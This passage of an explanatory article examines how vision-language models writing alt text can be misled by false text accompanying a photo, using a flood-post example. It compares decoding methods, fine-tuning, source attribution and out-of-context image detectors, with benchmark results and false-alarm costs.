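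Developers also have to remove the right input from the second calculation. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes a related technique that emphasizes the difference a piece of context makes. If a developer applied it to the Eastmere post by keeping the photograph and removing the post from the second calculation, the technique would favor "fleeing".

### How well the subtraction works

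Roh and colleagues tested a method called BUZZY, which subtracts half of the text-only logit from the logit with the image. Each score is half of what the formula gives with a = 1, so both rank answers in the same order. Averaged over five models and five multiple-choice benchmarks, accuracy rose from about 54.5% to 57.8%. The average time rose only from 0.22 to 0.30 seconds, because the second calculation doesn't have to process the image.

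Subtracting too much reduced the benefit. At 90% of the text-only logit, average accuracy fell to 55.57%, probably because the correction also removed useful support from the text. The text in these tests was mainly questions and answer options, so the gains don't show how well BUZZY would resist a false post.

HalluScope comes closer to that situation because its questions contain false assumptions. Khayatan and colleagues used it to test visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which replaces the image with a noisy copy in the second calculation. The gains were very small. VCD raised the share of false assumptions that LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected from 5.85% to 7.68%, and the share that Qwen2-VL-7B rejected from 57.96% to 58.36%. The comparison may be slightly unfair, since VCD chose words at random according to their probabilities while the other methods always took the most likely word.

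Long descriptions can also mention objects that are not in the image. Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation*, asked three models to describe 500 images in detail and counted the captions that mentioned at least one such object. M3ID is another contrastive method, and CEI is the adaptive version of the team's own method, Context Embedding Injection.

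| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-NeXT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 55.2% | 55.6% | 33.0% |
| VCD | 57.8% | 60.8% | 41.6% |
| M3ID | 56.2% | 72.8% | 42.0% |
| CEI | 34.0% | 32.2% | 26.4% |

Both contrastive methods increased the share of captions with an invented object in all three models. On AMBER, a different captioning benchmark, VCD lowered the share of responses with a hallucination from 48.1% to 37.3% for LLaVA-1.5 but raised it from 51.3% to 57.2% for LLaVA-NeXT. Developers can't assume that a method that helps with short answers will also help with descriptions.

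CEI saves the model's internal state after it has read the image and the prompt, then mixes that state into later steps to keep the description close to the image. This helped in tests without surrounding text. But if the prompt included the Eastmere post, the saved state would also reflect the post, and CEI might keep the description close to the post's claims.

The adaptive version of CEI runs the model twice for each token and needs access to its internal states, and BUZZY needs its logits. A company that gets only finished text from another company's model can't use either method. Some researchers have tried to increase models' attention to the image, but Fang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which changing visual attention did not necessarily remove a model's preference for language.

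### Training with true and false text

Training, which happens before a model receives a prompt, can change how the model responds to text. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 1,000 examples divided equally among five types: text without an image, image questions without added text, and image questions with matching, false or irrelevant text. The mixture gave the models practice in both using and rejecting text.

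| Accuracy on everyday photographs | LLaVA-NeXT-7B before | LLaVA-NeXT-7B after | Qwen2-VL-7B before | Qwen2-VL-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 79.45% | 77.48% | 85.51% | 84.18% |
| Matching text | 92.32% | 87.56% | 92.76% | 87.01% |
| False text | 28.69% | 71.25% | 50.79% | 82.72% |
| Irrelevant text | 79.43% | 77.32% | 83.70% | 84.00% |

The training raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy by 42.56 points when the text was false and lowered it by 4.76 points when the text matched the image. If every page had either matching or false text and all errors were equally bad, the training would do more good than harm once more than about 10% of pages had false text, or about 15% for Qwen2-VL-7B. A shop whose product descriptions are nearly always right might therefore do better without the training, but a service that describes photographs after disasters might benefit from it.

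These thresholds come from questions with short answers, so they are only a rough guide for alt text. The false sentences in training came from the same kind of source as those in the test, so the models may have learned to recognise their style. But the training also helped on other tasks. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's average accuracy across the three kinds of text rose from 46.44% to 72.29% on identifying website brands, though only from 41.03% to 41.63% on math problems.

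When the team left out the examples without images, models could start rejecting text indiscriminately, including helpful text. When describing an image for a blind reader, such a model might avoid the false claim about the mayor but also ignore a caption that correctly identifies a mountain range.

### Teaching a model to reject false assumptions

For training, Khayatan and colleagues paired a preferred answer that fit the image better with a rejected answer that contained a hallucination. In one pair, the preferred answer says there are no high heels in the picture, while the rejected one describes them. The team got many of these answers by giving the model a correct or incorrect hint about what an image contained.

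Their method, HalluVL-DPO, adapts direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. For each pair, it reduces this loss:

loss = −w × log σ(β × (r_preferred − r_rejected))

The term r is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the original model. The function σ converts the difference in r between the preferred and rejected answers to a number between 0 and 1, and the loss falls as the preferred answer's r rises relative to the rejected answer's. The weight w is 1 for nearly identical answers and 3 for pairs with a clear contrast. β, set at 0.1, controls how strongly the difference affects the loss.

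The team trained LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B on 20,000 examples with generated images. The table shows some results for the weighted version.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B before | LLaVA-1.5-7B after | Qwen2-VL-7B before | Qwen2-VL-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected a false assumption (HalluScope) | 5.85% | 84.65% | 57.96% | 82.83% |
| Recognised a present object (HalluScope) | 94.85% | 84.30% | 93.32% | 92.03% |
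| Accepted a true assumption (CP-Bench) | 100% | 72.43% | 87.97% | 69.59% |
| Mentioned an absent object in a caption (CHAIR) | 53.0% | 14.8% | 37.8% | 19.4% |

The models became much better at rejecting false assumptions, and their captions contained fewer invented objects. But they rejected more than a quarter of the true assumptions on CP-Bench, a separate benchmark. LLaVA-1.5-7B originally scored 100%, but it accepted nearly every assumption, true or false, so that score is weak evidence that it could tell them apart.

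In alt text, this caution could make a model deny something the picture shows. Suppose a post correctly mentions the bell on a guide dog's collar, but the description says there is no bell. A blind reader who trusted the description would doubt a true post.

The false assumptions in HalluScope are about objects and appear in questions put to the model, so the results don't show how the training would affect a false name or a claim about why a street flooded. Like contrastive decoding, the training requires access that many customers of commercial models don't have, but a developer could do it once and then run the model at normal speed.

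### Saying where a name came from

A photograph doesn't show a stranger's name, whatever training or decoding method the model uses. If the name might be useful, the description can say where it came from: "A woman in a red coat stands beside a parked car in a flooded street. The post names her as Mayor Anna Reyes."

This wording is accurate only if the post identifies the woman in the photograph. The Eastmere post says only that Reyes is helping residents, so a better sentence would be: "The post mentions Mayor Anna Reyes, but the photo doesn't show whether this is her." The attribution has to reflect how clearly the page connects the name to the picture, or readers can mistake a guess for something the page states.

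Attributing each detail to the image or the surrounding text keeps names that contrastive decoding might remove and lets readers judge the source. It also makes descriptions longer, which matters to people who listen to them. The system has to track where each statement came from, which is easier if it describes the image before reading the page.

MacLeod and colleagues found that the wording of general warnings about uncertainty made no significant difference to trust when a description fit its tweet. Attribution might work better, though their experiment didn't test it, because it applies to one statement and shows why that statement needs checking.

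Offering both a context-free and a context-aware description, as Mohanbabu and Pavel's extension does, would let readers notice the differences themselves, but they would have to listen to both and work out what the differences mean. A site could read the context-aware description by default and provide a simple command for the other, though readers who found the first one plausible might have no reason to use the command.

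### Detecting a photograph with the wrong text

A system could make that comparison itself and report a mismatch. Researchers have built detectors for out-of-context images, which are real photographs paired with misleading text. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which such images were the most common type of visual misinformation that 49 fact-checking organisations verified in 2026.

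Some detectors use only the picture and its text. *NewsCaption* (Singh and Aneja, 2024) describes one that compares two captions for the same picture. If both captions refer to the same objects but give them different contexts, the detector marks the captions as out of context. This method needs a second caption, which many web pages don't have.

In *UNMATCH*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) compare parts of a single claim with parts of its picture. Their system divides the picture into 196 patches, then finds the patch that best matches each token of the claim and the token that best matches each patch. A classifier uses these matches, along with features of the whole picture and claim, to estimate whether the pair is false.

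For the Eastmere post, "residents" should match the image weakly because it shows nobody for the woman to help. But "Eastmere" would also match weakly, even if the photographer took the picture there. The system's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on true and false pairs, was 71.05% on 838 pairs from the fact-checking site Snopes, some of which had edited images. Guessing would score 50%.

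Other detectors search for outside evidence. Sniffer first checks whether the image contradicts its caption, then searches online for where the image came from. If it found the Eastmere photograph in a five-year-old article about another town, it could show that the post was misleading even though nothing in the picture contradicted the name "Eastmere".

The search can turn up reports that don't help date or place the photograph, or it can miss the original. *SAFE-MR* (2026) points out that a report on the same topic doesn't establish where or when someone took a photograph. An article confirming that Eastmere flooded would therefore be little evidence of where or when this picture was taken. An old photograph may also be hard to find. In *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), reverse image search found the original source for only 26% of videos, compared with up to 60% for repeated text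 searches. Still photographs may be easier to trace than video frames, but a new photograph may have no earlier copy.

### What false alarms would cost

Jaidka and colleagues reproduce Sniffer's results on NewsCLIPpings, a large collection of matched and mismatched news images. Sniffer was right about 86.9% of the mismatched pairs and 91.8% of the matched ones, so it gave a false alarm for 8.2% of the matched pairs. How often its warnings would be right on the web depends on how common mismatches are:

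| Share of posts with a mismatched image | Correct warnings per 1,000 posts | False alarms per 1,000 posts | Chance that a warning is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 81 | 10% |
| 20% | 174 | 66 | 73% |
| 50% | 435 | 41 | 91% |

If 1% of posts had mismatched images, nine out of ten of the detector's warnings would be wrong. It could still be useful where mismatches are more common, such as in a feed full of recycled disaster photographs, but its false warnings could annoy users of a shopping site.

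These figures may also be optimistic, because the mismatched pairs in NewsCLIPpings were generated automatically and real misinformation may be harder to recognise. Singh and Aneja note that changing captions can leave language patterns that a detector can learn without using the image. *NepOOC-M* (2026) found that the text alone often provided enough information in its own benchmark, largely because of how the benchmark was built.

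Checks that need less computation can be much less accurate. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) used CLIP to detect misleading questions about absent objects. On 1,200 test items, it caught 37.7% of the misleading questions and wrongly flagged 21.3% of the others. A site that used a similar check on every post would miss most mismatches and warn readers about many pictures that match the text.

A sighted reader can often dismiss an obvious false alarm by looking at the picture. A blind reader may have to ask someone or decide without help whether to believe the post. If the post contains a real evacuation order, a false alarm could lead someone to ignore the order. Frequent false alarms could also lead readers to ignore correct warnings.

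The wording of a notice can limit the damage. "This photo is out of context" is a judgment about the whole post, and it could lead a reader to reject everything in it. "The post mentions residents, but the photo shows only one woman" describes only a difference between the text and the photo, and leaves open whether she helped residents elsewhere. This second notice would be wrong only if the system missed or misread something in the picture.

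People seem to act on such explanations. Jaidka and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which people mistook some out-of-context posts for real ones, then corrected 87% of these mistakes after reading Sniffer's explanations. A persuasive explanation of a false alarm could presumably mislead readers too.

Their own experiment, with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore, compared a written explanation, links to evidence and a chatbot based on Sniffer's procedure. All three made people slightly less willing to share false claims. The chatbot also improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

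A week later, without the corrections, none of the groups did better than people who had never received one. The chatbot group did worse than those people, and in India it also did worse on claims the chatbot had never discussed. The study wasn't about screen reader users, but it gives developers reason to provide a notice whenever there is a mismatch, rather than expect earlier notices to have taught readers to find mismatches themselves.
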